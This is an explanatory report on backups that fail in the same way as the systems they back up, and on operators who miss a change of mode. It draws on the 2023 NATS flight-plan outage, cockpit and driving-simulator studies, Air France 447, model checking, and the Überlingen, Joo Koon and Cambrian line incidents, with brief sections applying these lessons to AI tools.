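On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS lost the system that converts incoming flight plans into a format its other equipment can use. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, explains how:

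1. At 8:32 a.m. the main system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and searched it for the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace.
2. It found the entry point. The next two candidates for the exit point were missing from the airline's original plan, so the software rejected them and moved on to Deauville in France, which has the code DVL.
3. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated them as the same place.
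4. The flight now appeared to leave British airspace well before entering it. The main system disconnected itself so that it would not send controllers bad data.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected itself as well.

All five steps took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, had left out the necessary logic by mistake.

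This counts against the fourth view, because the faulty software was in constant use. None of the more than 15 million flight plans it had processed since 2018 had contained this combination. Daily use is good for finding faults that ordinary traffic triggers, but it can miss a rare one for years.

The faulty plan also stayed at the front of a queue, so the system received it again after every restart. NATS engineers worked on the problem for more than four hours before they called the supplier, who found the fix in about half an hour.

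### What manual working cost

Staff could still type in flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour. A store of flight data for the next four hours kept traffic moving at first. AWS similarly sends its servers login credentials many hours ahead. But flight plans go out of date as aircraft change speed or route, so staff had to spend much of their time correcting them.

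NATS says it limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, about three-quarters of expected demand. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. There were no safety incidents, so the manual fallback protected people in the air. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the CAA review puts the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

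The review panel asked what a better manual backup would cost. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that this was not justified, partly because so much typing would introduce errors. The decision is closer on financial grounds alone, because the staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss of this size every seven to nine years. Airlines and passengers bore much of that loss, which may weaken NATS's incentive to pay for a backup.

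A cheaper remedy is to keep the backup from processing an input that has just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have done this. NATS reasonably worried about skipping flight plans, because the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and a missing plan could leave a controller without correct information about an aircraft. But the backup could set the suspect plan aside, alert a person to deal with it, and continue with the rest. It could still shut down if several plans failed in quick succession.

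### Identical copies of an AI model

None of these failures involved AI, but identical copies of a model have the same weakness. They have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they tend to make the same mistake on the same input. A second copy is useful if a server breaks, but it is little help if the model has never learned about a certain kind of storm. Two models from different companies may also share that gap if they learned from similar data.

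AI could also make a common-mode failure harder to notice. The NATS software shut down and set off alarms, whereas a learned model may give a plausible wrong answer and keep running. An identical backup would probably give the same answer, and staff might take that as confirmation.

A backup that uses a different method is a better check, but it will often disagree when nothing is wrong. Suppose a learned program predicts that an aircraft will climb at 2,100 feet per minute, and a fixed table gives 1,800. After five minutes the predicted heights differ by 1,500 feet, more than the 1,000 feet that controllers commonly keep between aircraft. The difference alone doesn't show which prediction is wrong. If an alarm sounds at every gap of 100 feet per minute, staff will soon ignore it, but if it sounds only at 1,000 feet per minute, it will miss most errors. To choose a sensible threshold, engineers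 need to know how far the two methods differ on thousands of ordinary flights, which is a good reason to run both all the time.

Amazon's idea of choosing between answers at random is harder to apply here because the two methods are not equally good, but the increase in errors can still be small. If the learned program is badly wrong on 5% of flights and the table on 8%, using the table for one flight in twenty raises the overall rate only to 5.15%. Where a worse answer could put someone in danger, the backup should run in parallel without affecting the live service.

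### The price of a different backup

A backup with different software has to be written, tested and approved separately. NATS pays for this in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the CAA panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing it more widely. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans. Sha's calculation about splitting a budget between several versions also applies here, unless the backup is much simpler than the main system, as in Simplex.

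An extra backup can make a system less safe. In Hong Kong, the third computer lacked the conflict zone data that the main computer had. EMSD's consultants found that nobody had clearly shown why the third computer was needed, and thought it undermined the benefit of using proven core software.

AWS has a partial solution that doesn't require a second program. It runs independent copies of its services in separate groups of data centres, and avoids updating more than one group at a time. If an update contains a new fault, the other groups should still work. An organisation that uses AI could do the same by keeping the previous version of a model running while it introduces a new one. This would not have helped NATS in 2023, because both copies of its program had contained the fault for years.

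### Switching on a schedule

If a backup can't share the daily work, an organisation can still switch to it at regular intervals. This shows whether the backup still starts, and it keeps engineers familiar with the procedure for switching in both directions. The first switches should happen at quiet times, but later ones need realistic traffic, since Amazon's database failed only under the full load.

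Switching can itself cause an outage. If each switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, switching every week for ten years carries about a 5% chance of at least one outage. That risk may be acceptable for a website, but for a railway it makes sense to rehearse in a simulator first and to start with few trains.

The tests should also check that the backup refuses dangerous requests. EMSD found that nobody had fully simulated conflicting routes with the third computer in charge. Trying to send two simulated trains over the same crossover would probably have exposed the error before any real train moved.

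## Do operators notice that the mode has changed? Experiments and formal models

Engineers can learn from rehearsals whether a backup works, but not whether the people who rely on it will notice when it takes over during an ordinary shift. This matters especially when the fallback is a person, who can't take over until they know they have to.

### Airline pilots and the flight management system

Some of the best-known research on mode awareness comes from airliner cockpits. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots on the flight management system of a Boeing 737-300, a computer that can follow a programmed route and control the aircraft's speed and altitude. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San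 Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor acting as co-pilot and air traffic controller. Sarter and Woods built the flight around situations that had troubled pilots in their earlier studies, and asked the pilots questions during quieter periods.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most struggled with rarer situations. For example, if the pilot pulls the thrust levers back below 64 knots during take-off, the 737's automatic throttle pushes them forward again, so the pilot has to disconnect it to abandon the take-off. When Sarter and Woods asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out this step.

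The test most like a silent drop-out came near the end of the flight, when the aircraft was following a radio beam, the glideslope, down towards the runway. The researchers cut off the signal at about 3,000 feet. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate, and the glideslope indicator disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at that display. Sarter and Woods doubt that this "cueing by absence", which requires an operator to remember what used to be there, is a good way to signal a fault.

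They blame two problems that reinforce each other. The displays gave pilots little feedback about what the automation was doing, and the pilots had gaps in their knowledge of how it worked. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." With so little feedback, a pilot could fly for years without discovering such gaps.

Many of the questions concerned hypothetical events, so the answers are better evidence of what pilots knew than of what they would have noticed. The glideslope test is more direct evidence of noticing, but nobody timed the responses, so it doesn't show how common the long delays were. Experience did help with simpler slips. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

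### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, at least one of the pilots noticed the change to a fallback mode almost immediately.

The A330's flight computers normally stop pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. That night, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers, working as designed, rejected the airspeed data, disconnected the autopilot and changed to a fallback mode with fewer protections. Airbus calls this mode alternate law. *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, a summary of the accident, reports that the change removed the protection against raising the nose too far.

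The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. Eleven seconds later, the co-pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". This co-pilot had practised flying in alternate law in a simulator while training for the Airbus A320 in 1998. But the pilot at the controls repeatedly raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilot kept raising the nose.

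The stall warning stopped when the speed measurements became invalid, although by then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The silence meant that the computers had no usable data, whereas it would normally suggest that the aircraft was not stalling. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again.

Code7700, a website for pilots, suggests the crew may still have been thinking as if the aircraft could not stall, because they had spent all their flight time in the normal mode. This is plausible, but a recording can't establish what pilots believed. The crew were also dealing with false speed readings, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier.

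The fallback was conventional software, but the same thing could happen with AI. The co-pilot named the active mode and would have passed any test limited to identifying it, but the crew still did not fly the way that mode required.

### When driving automation fails without an alert

Researchers can study the moment of failure more closely in cars, because a driving simulator lets them repeat it many times. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) had 30 drivers supervise a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched off 12 times for each driver, with no sound or message. Each time, the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees, which moved the car very slightly sideways, and a dashboard icon changed. During one drive, the drivers only had to watch the road and read words on roadside signs. During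 the other, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

The drivers took back control after all 360 failures. On average this took about 1.5 seconds with the signs alone and 2.2 seconds with the arrows as well. (One sentence of the paper swaps these averages, but according to both its abstract and its discussion, the arrows slowed drivers down.) At 70 mph, a car travels about 22 metres in the extra time. The centre of the car left its lane in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, and 35 of those 50 happened with the arrows.

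Drivers responded faster on bends (1.5 seconds) than on straight road (2.4 seconds), probably because they could see that the car was no longer following the curve. Responding faster did not always keep them safe, since 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends, where the car needed more correction.

Drivers looked at the dashboard area more often just after a failure than before it. With the signs alone, 19% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) were on this area in the ten seconds before a failure and 33% in the two seconds after. With the arrows, the share rose from 9% to 25%. Some of these fixations may have been on the steering wheel, because the researchers counted it as part of the same area. Many drivers probably felt or saw the car move and then looked down to check the icon. If so, the icon was more useful for confirming the change than for drawing attention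 to it.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied how quickly a simulated car went off course. Twenty staff and students supervised the car on tight bends at about 18 mph. Each completed 192 trials of 15 seconds. In every trial the steering developed a constant error that would take the car off the road in anywhere from about two seconds to nearly twenty, depending on the trial. In half the trials, participants also counted certain letters they heard, a task that left their eyes free.

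Let F be the number of seconds the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened, and let L be 1 with the listening task and 0 without it. Leaving out one very small term, the average time remaining when drivers took over was

margin = 0.33 + 0.36F − 0.10L seconds.

The response time is F minus the time left to correct the failure. In the fastest failure that the researchers repeated (F = 2.2 seconds), drivers without the listening task responded after about 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left. In a much gentler failure (F = 7.1 seconds), they responded after 4.2 seconds, with 2.9 seconds left. Drivers noticed gentle failures later but still had more time to correct them.

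Participants left the road only nine times, in 0.25% of trials. For a failure with F = 2, Mole and colleagues' model predicted that 1.3% of other drivers would leave the road without the listening task and 4.4% with it. Those figures assume that drivers expect a failure, but other research suggests that people who don't expect to take over respond about a second later. When Mole and colleagues added a second to the response time, the model predicted that more than 75% of cars would leave their lane if the automation stopped steering on a typical rural or motorway bend.

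This prediction shows how little time there is to spare, but it is much less certain than the measurements because it applies a delay from planned handovers to a different kind of event. The listening task also reduced the margin, even though drivers could keep watching the road, so a system that checks only where a driver is looking could miss some distraction.

The car went visibly off course, which gave these drivers a clue that many users of AI advice would lack. Safe-D (2021), an American university research programme, used crash records and an experiment on silent failures to model how drivers brake and steer, and also found that visual cues were important. But if a less accurate program takes over predicting climb rates, the controller may see no change on the screen.

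### Real roads and the newest experiments

Evidence from real roads is harder to get because researchers can't safely switch off a car's automated steering without warning in traffic. Asking users is safer, and *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) does this with Tesla users, but drivers can only describe the mode changes they noticed.

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Louw and colleagues report that the software treated the pedestrian as a false detection until the last second, while the safety driver was watching a show on a phone. The automation stayed on throughout, so an icon showing whether it was on would have been correct but would not have helped the driver.

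*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines this kind of failure in a simulated car that keeps driving itself but heads towards a side collision with a motorcycle. The driver has to notice the danger without feeling the steering fail. This is a more realistic test of an AI that misreads a scene than switching the automation off would be. But the failure happened in every automated trial, so drivers could learn to expect it even though the researchers varied the motorcycle's position.

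### Measuring mode awareness

The simplest way to measure mode awareness is to pause a simulation, cover the screens and ask which mode is active, but this may prompt people to check the mode more often afterwards. Sarter and Woods instead asked pilots what they expected to see next. During the take-off run, only five of the 20 pilots expected both of the important mode indications. Predicting is a harder test than naming the current mode, and would probably have revealed more aboard Air France 447.

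Accuracy scores can mislead if the system is nearly always in one mode. If a tool works normally 95% of the time, a controller who never looks at the label and always answers "normal" will be right 95% of the time but miss every fallback. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people recognise the fallback and how often they think it is active when it isn't.

Another approach is to create a mode error and see whether the operator reacts. Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested pilots on the autopilot's vertical modes this way in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*. Behaviour is stronger evidence than an answer to a question, but a slow response is ambiguous because the operator may have missed the change, or noticed it and spent a few seconds deciding what to do.

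Eye tracking can help to separate these. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of research on automated vehicles and disability, describes a method that infers from older drivers' gaze whether they think the car is driving itself. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people checked the speedometer less often when the car drove itself and moved their eyes around more during handovers, differences that such a method could use. However, these are averages for people in a known mode, and a useful monitor would have to recognise when an individual driver is mistaken about the mode. Gaze also can't show whether people understand what they see, as with the pilots who looked straight at the missing glideslope indicator.

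Simulators probably make people look more alert than they would be at work. The drivers in Louw and colleagues' study faced six failures in each drive of about 12 minutes and knew that failures would come. Even so, they got faster with practice, from an average of 2.2 seconds for the first failure of each type to 1.6 seconds for the third. Someone who meets one failure in five years gets no such practice, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence about how people handle rare failures.

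Simulator studies may also underestimate how well drivers respond on real roads. Louw and colleagues point out that real danger may make drivers more attentive. Mole and colleagues' simulator didn't move and had no engine or road noise, which may have deprived participants of useful clues. Differences between conditions, such as the delay caused by a second task, are probably more reliable than the response times themselves.

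### Searching for mismatches with a computer

Experiments can test only a few sequences of events, but a formal model can cover every sequence if it is simple enough. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the machine and the operator's beliefs about it as sets of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker runs the two together and searches every combination they can reach. If the beliefs stop matching the machine, the model checker prints the steps that led to the mismatch.

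Rushby tried this on the MD-88 that climbed past 5,000 feet, an event that took place in a simulator during a NASA study of 22 airline crews. The pilot in Rushby's model believes that once altitude capture is armed, the aircraft will level off at the chosen height unless the pilot cancels it. The beliefs match the machine as long as

pilot expects to level off = (capture is armed OR the autopilot is already levelling off).

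The checker found a mismatch in 0.24 seconds:

1. The pilot arms the capture. Both sides of the equation are true.
2. The aircraft nears the chosen height. The autopilot starts to level off and disarms the capture. Both sides are still true.
3. The pilot selects a new vertical speed. The autopilot stops levelling off, and the capture is no longer armed. The right side is now false, but the pilot still expects to level off.

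The only sign that the aircraft had become vulnerable was that a word disappeared from one window of a display, another case in which the cue was something missing.

Fixing the design was harder than finding the fault. Rushby first tried a repair that other researchers had proposed. An engineer working by hand could easily have stopped there, but the checker found a new mismatch that those researchers had not reported. The next version had a mismatch too. After one more change, the checker explored all seven reachable states and found no mismatches.

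The same method can find problems in road vehicles. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, report that 52 transitions in a system's specification had at least one kind of ambiguity in the information the interface gives the driver. Another 23 broke the rule that the system should behave deterministically. Designers should look at these transitions, but the counts don't measure how often a driver would encounter a problem.

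Researchers have to choose what the imaginary operator believes, which is a weakness of the method. Rushby suggests taking the beliefs from training materials and expert advice. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that real mental models change as people learn and forget, but argue that a problem found with a typical model may also trouble real users. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation, which can follow a situation in more detail.

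### A worked example

Suppose a tool with three modes warns an air traffic controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. In AI mode, it can predict conflicts between turning aircraft. In rules mode, it projects every aircraft along a straight line, so it misses some of those conflicts. In off mode, it gives no warnings. The display shows "active" in both AI and rules modes, and "off" in off mode.

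Suppose the training manual describes only the AI mode, so the controller takes "active" to mean AI. Also suppose that the controller starts with the correct belief and reads every change on the display. There are nine pairs of actual and believed modes:

| Actual mode and label | Controller believes AI | Controller believes rules | Controller believes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, "active" | Reachable, correct | Not reachable | Not reachable |
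| Rules, "active" | **Reachable, wrong** | Not reachable | Not reachable |
| Off, "off" | Not reachable | Not reachable | Reachable, correct |

A single AI failure is enough to cause the mismatch, because the rules take over while the label stays the same. Mode confusion occurs if an aircraft then turns towards another and the controller expects a warning that may never come.

The designers now label the three modes "AI", "rules" and "off". When the AI fails, the label changes, and the controller reads it and updates their belief about the mode. The only reachable pairs of actual and believed mode are the three in which the two match, so a model checker would report no error.

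That result depends on the assumption that the controller reads every change. If the controller can miss one in the model, the wrong pair becomes reachable again, and so do all the others. For example, the controller could miss the AI's return and still believe the rules are in use. Rushby tested something similar by adding a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed. A light that showed the true state prevented any surprise, but only because the modeled pilot always looked at it before acting. Rushby notes that the method doesn't cover demands on an operator's attention.

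Experiments are needed to measure how often controllers miss a mode change. Suppose the tool falls back 20 times a year, for three hours each time. With the old label, a controller on duty throughout would be wrong about the mode for up to 60 hours a year. With the new label, a controller who missed one change in ten and didn't notice it later would be wrong for about 6 hours. That would be a large improvement from changing a label, but model checking can't establish whether controllers would miss one change in ten or one in two.

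The search also has to compare the controller's expectations, not just the mode names. A controller might correctly read the mode as "rules" and still believe that the tool predicts turns.

### Better displays or fewer modes?

Some researchers would solve the problem mainly by giving operators better information. Bredereke and Lankenau cite a proposal by Degani and Heymann to check formally that the display contains everything the user needs to avoid mode confusion. The glideslope test supports this approach, since a clear message would probably have attracted attention sooner than an empty space. The worked example also supports it, because even a very careful controller could not distinguish two modes with the same label.

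Sarter and Woods also want better displays, but they argue that designers have created too many modes. The 737's system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and pilots coped by using only a few. Each extra mode gives the operator more to learn and keep track of. With n modes, there are n(n − 1) ways to be wrong about which one is active. That makes 6 for the conflict-warning tool and 12 for the solar telescope, which has four levels of operation. This count grows quickly, though it exaggerates the problem because some of these mistakes are harmless or impossible.

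Displays may also be insufficient for a psychological reason. Bredereke and Lankenau report a criticism by Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that people tend to notice evidence that confirms the mode they already believe is active. A controller who is sure the AI is running may look at the label and miss that it has changed.

However, removing modes can take away a fallback that operators need. On Air France 447, the computers had just rejected the airspeed data, so they could hardly have kept all the normal protections. The crew needed some kind of fallback and needed to know how to fly in it, which they would not have learned from a clearer label or a shorter list of modes.

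For the conflict-warning tool, the designers could drop the rules mode and let the tool switch off when the AI fails. The change would then be much easier to understand, but the controller would lose every warning. Suppose the rules miss 20% of conflicts. A controller who knows the tool is degraded or off misses 5% of the conflicts it doesn't report, while one who trusts it misses 20% of them. If these failures are independent, the share of conflicts that nobody catches is:

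- 1% with the rules on and the controller aware of it (20% of 5%)
- 4% with the rules on and the controller unaware of it (20% of 20%)
- 5% with the tool off and the controller aware of it

On these invented figures, the designers should keep the rules mode and label it clearly. Without the label, the fallback is only slightly better than no tool. If unaware controllers missed 30% of unreported conflicts instead of 20%, the figure for the unlabelled fallback would rise to 6%, and switching the tool off would be safer.

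## Rail and air traffic records of protection lost without warning

Researchers using a simulator decide what will fail and when, but investigators of a real failure have to work out afterwards what each person knew. They have done this for a mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002, a train collision in Singapore in 2017 and a loss of speed limits on a Welsh railway the same year. None of the systems involved used AI. In each case, staff kept working without realising that a protection had been lost.

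### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives times in UTC, two hours behind local time.

Engineers had planned about six hours of work that night to redraw the boundaries between blocks of upper airspace. The work cut the connection between the main radar computer and the controllers' screens. At 21:13 the workstations went into fallback mode, in which a different computer drew the radar picture.

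The controllers lost three functions from their screens. The fallback computer had no link to the flight plans, so it could not automatically match new radar targets with flights. The screens no longer showed a bar for judging distances. Zurich had introduced the bar after an incident in May 2001 in which one of that night's controllers, also working alone, misjudged the separation between two aircraft. The screens also no longer showed the short-term conflict alert (STCA), which warns that two aircraft are about to come too close.

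Soon after 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres also went out of service. The controller had at first refused to release them because he needed them. He agreed a few minutes later, when a departing system manager told him that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and that a backup telephone system was available.

The audible conflict alert still worked because the main computer kept calculating in the background and sent its audible warnings to a separate loudspeaker over a direct connection that the engineers had left in place. If the main computer had failed, the controllers would have lost both alerts. The same name, "fallback mode", therefore covered two situations with different protections.

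The loudspeaker alert was a poor substitute for the visual alert on the screen, which appears two minutes before aircraft come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The audible alert sounds only when they are already that close. It sounded once and did not require acknowledgement. That night it sounded at 21:35:00, 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody in the control room heard it, although later checks found no fault.

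#### What the controller knew

The controller knew that he was in fallback mode. He remembered that it required 7 nautical miles between aircraft instead of the usual 5, and he tried to match a flight to its radar target by hand. But he wasn't aware that the visual alert had gone. (Elsewhere, BFU puts it slightly differently and says that he remembered this only later.)

A memorandum dated 25 June had listed the affected systems and the need for controllers to work in fallback mode. It did not explain what they would lose in that mode or mention the telephone lines. The controller hadn't read it, but he would not have learned about the alert from it. The system manager's spoken briefing didn't cover the alert either. Most of the Zurich controllers whom investigators interviewed were not fully familiar with what they lost in fallback mode and did not regularly train for it.

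The two aircraft were at the same height and 64 nautical miles apart when the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich at 21:30:11. The controller did not notice the conflict. He was also handling a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, so he had to move between two workstations whose screens showed the airspace at different scales. He tried seven times to call the airport, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

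The BFU estimated that the visual alert would have appeared at roughly 21:33:00, about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller could still have kept the aircraft properly separated with an ordinary instruction at 21:33:49, so he would have had about 45 seconds to look at the screen and speak to one of the crews.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, did get a conflict alert, at 21:33:24. They phoned Zurich eleven times but couldn't get through. Nobody had told them about the work. Zurich's lines became available again at 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller there, and he didn't answer the calls that then came in.

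He noticed the danger himself and, at 21:34:49, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment on board both aircraft, which works independently of controllers, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their equipment, so both aircraft descended. The controller saw the Tupolev going down, thought the problem was solved and turned his attention back to the Airbus. He did not hear the Boeing's crew report that they were descending too.

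#### How much the fallback mode mattered

BFU does not list the fallback mode among the causes. It names the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against their equipment's advice, and incomplete and partly contradictory rules about that equipment. It also blames managers for having let one controller work alone on quiet nights for years while the other rested. The second controller had left at about 21:15, two minutes after the fallback began. A system manager and a technical expert were present and could have helped, but nobody had told the remaining controller what they were there to do.

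The investigators also concluded that the radar in fallback mode was good enough for safe operation, because controllers must be able to work without a conflict alert. This is reasonable if there are two controllers and working telephones. That night a single controller, busy with another aircraft, had neither the alert nor a reliable telephone. Zurich could perhaps have coped with any one of these problems, but its risk manager didn't know about the planned work, so could not assess them together.

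In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, written for EUROCONTROL, Johnson (2004) found that the accident report contained little about how to assess the risks of such an upgrade beforehand. The report's recommendations on planning maintenance and on backup telephones did not correspond to any of the causes it listed. This criticism is fair because the loss of the alert and telephones was foreseeable in a way that the Airbus's delay was not.

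### Joo Koon, 15 November 2017

In Singapore, staff knew that a train had lost one layer of protection, but they believed a second layer was still there.

The East West Line was changing to a new signalling system. The old system still controlled trains between Pasir Ris and Pioneer, while the new one ran in the background. The new system controlled trains west of Pioneer, including at Joo Koon station. Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision*, a detailed reconstruction on an enthusiasts' website, draws on two press conferences held by Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), the operator SMRT and the supplier Thales. It is less authoritative than a full investigation report, but ministerial statements support its main points.

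The new system keeps trains apart by maintaining what officials call a protective bubble around each one. To do this correctly, it needs each train's position and length. If a train's onboard equipment develops a fault, a second bubble should protect the train. The software then treats the train as an obstruction and lets it move only under manual control, at no more than 18 km/h.

Both layers failed early that morning, but the collision happened more than two and a half hours later:

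1. At about 5:38 a.m. a train left its depot with a fault in its on-board equipment, probably a broken connection between the computers at its two ends. The new system recorded the train as three cars long, although it had six.
2. Near Clementi station, the train passed a set of points with a circuit that engineers had not yet modified for the new signalling. This unexpectedly switched off the second layer.
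3. The train carried passengers under the old signalling, which still protected it. Drivers on that part of the line could not see the new system's instruments.
4. At Pioneer, the new system took control. The driver saw the fault and reported it. The train could now travel at only 18 km/h, and staff planned to empty it at Joo Koon and return it to the depot.
5. The train reached Joo Koon at 8:18. Staff had to open the platform doors manually, and while they were open, a separate protection marked the whole platform as occupied. A second train, carrying 517 passengers, stopped 36 m behind the first.
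6. At 8:20 the first train's driver closed the platform doors, which removed that protection. The system allowed for only three cars at the platform, so the second train moved forward automatically and hit the first at about 16 km/h.

If each car was about 23 m long and the missing cars were at the rear, the system would have calculated a gap of about 105 m instead of 36 m.

The LTA first gave a slightly different account, reported by the Malaysian news outlet Astro Awani, in which the loss of protection at the faulty circuit had made the train appear as three cars. According to the later reconstruction, the length error began at the depot, and the faulty circuit removed the layer of protection that should have made it harmless. Thales had also connected the new system's active and background parts two days earlier, which may help explain why the problem hadn't appeared before.

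#### Why staff trusted the second layer

Drivers and controllers had learned in training that at least one protective bubble would always remain where the new system was in control. In *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw (2018) said that staff did not know the bubble could be deactivated. Thales had not anticipated this either, because it required failures in a particular order.

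The visible fault may even have reassured the control centre staff. The second layer was supposed to impose a limit of 18 km/h, so a slow train under manual control would have looked like evidence that this layer was working. According to Torque, a Singapore motoring magazine, the staff left the second train in automatic mode because they did not expect the remaining protection to fail.

Khaw said that if staff had known, the second train's driver could have switched to manual control or, as a last resort, pressed the emergency stop button. The train's logs showed that the driver couldn't brake in time. A train covers 36 m in about eight seconds at 16 km/h, and this one started from rest, so the driver may have had a little longer. That is enough time to press a button, but perhaps not to realise that an automatic train isn't going to stop.

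Khaw (2018) reports in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that the collision injured 37 people and that hospitals discharged all of them within a week. The minister blamed a flaw in the new system's software logic and the complications of running two signalling systems on one line. Thales corrected the software and modified the circuit at the points. The authorities also separated the two parts of the line until the whole line could use the new signalling.

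The LTA concluded in *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* that SMRT's actions did not cause the collision. This seems fair to the staff, who acted on their training. But "always" is a strong claim about new software, and whoever put it into the training should have asked what evidence supported it.

### The Cambrian line, 20 October 2017

The failure on the Cambrian line in Wales is the clearest of the three cases of protection lost without warning, because the signallers' screen showed a protection that was no longer there. Nobody was hurt. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reconstructs the failure in detail.

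Since 2011, trains on the line have received their instructions by radio instead of from lineside signals. A central computer sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, and equipment on the train enforces both. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal. A server stores these and sends them to the central computer.

Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train requested a section of track that the system had already allocated to another train. The central computer responded by restarting, as its designers intended. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

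The central computer kept temporary restrictions in memory that a restart wipes. The server was supposed to send them again after the restart, but this time it did not. The signallers' terminal still showed all seven restrictions as loaded, with green flags, and enabled the button for resuming service. The procedure was to compare the screen with a printed list, and the two would have matched. Trains were moving again by about 11:19 p.m.

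The next morning, three trains ran over the affected line without the restrictions, and none of their drivers reported a problem. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h shortly after 10 a.m., and its driver reported a fault with the information on the cab display. The restriction was meant to give people using a level crossing enough time to get across after a train came into view. If they could see 200 m along the track, they would have 24 seconds at 30 km/h but 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

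#### One fault behind the data and the display

The server's software had several parts, called threads, that ran side by side. Three of them formed a chain between the signallers and the central computer:

signallers' terminal ↔ Supervision thread ↔ Operation thread ↔ communications thread ↔ central computer

Because the Operation thread had stopped, the central computer received no restrictions after the restart, and the terminal received no notice that they were missing. The terminal was designed to update its display only when the Operation thread sent it a change, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart.

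The other two threads kept running and, every half second, correctly confirmed that the connections to the terminal and the central computer were working. Nothing checked whether the Operation thread was still passing data between the two.

European standards required the system to meet the strictest of four safety levels, but the server was built only to the second-lowest. Its designer, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers to make up the difference by comparing a printed list of restrictions with those on a screen. This check required the screen to show what the central computer held. It showed an old copy of the restrictions instead, so the check failed.

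RAIB found that the written requirements called for an accurate display but did not state that its data should travel by a separate route. The software developers in Spain therefore probably did not know that they needed a separate route. On a related French railway, Ansaldo STS had changed the central computer so that it kept its restrictions after a restart. It saw no need to make the same change in Wales because it believed the signallers' check was reliable, and the hazard remained.

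#### The clues nobody saw

The Operation thread may have stopped up to three weeks before the restart. The restrictions had loaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September. Even with the thread stopped, the central computer would still have held the restrictions and sent them to trains. Signallers would have noticed a problem only if they had tried to add or change a restriction.

RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped the thread, but it can't be certain. While restoring the service, staff deleted the database, and the system overwrote some of the logs. Engineers later produced the same symptoms on a replica by stopping the thread.

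There were a few clues. After a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear and reappear green one at a time. This time they would all have reappeared green at once, but signallers did not have to watch the sequence. When the thread stopped, an error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked.

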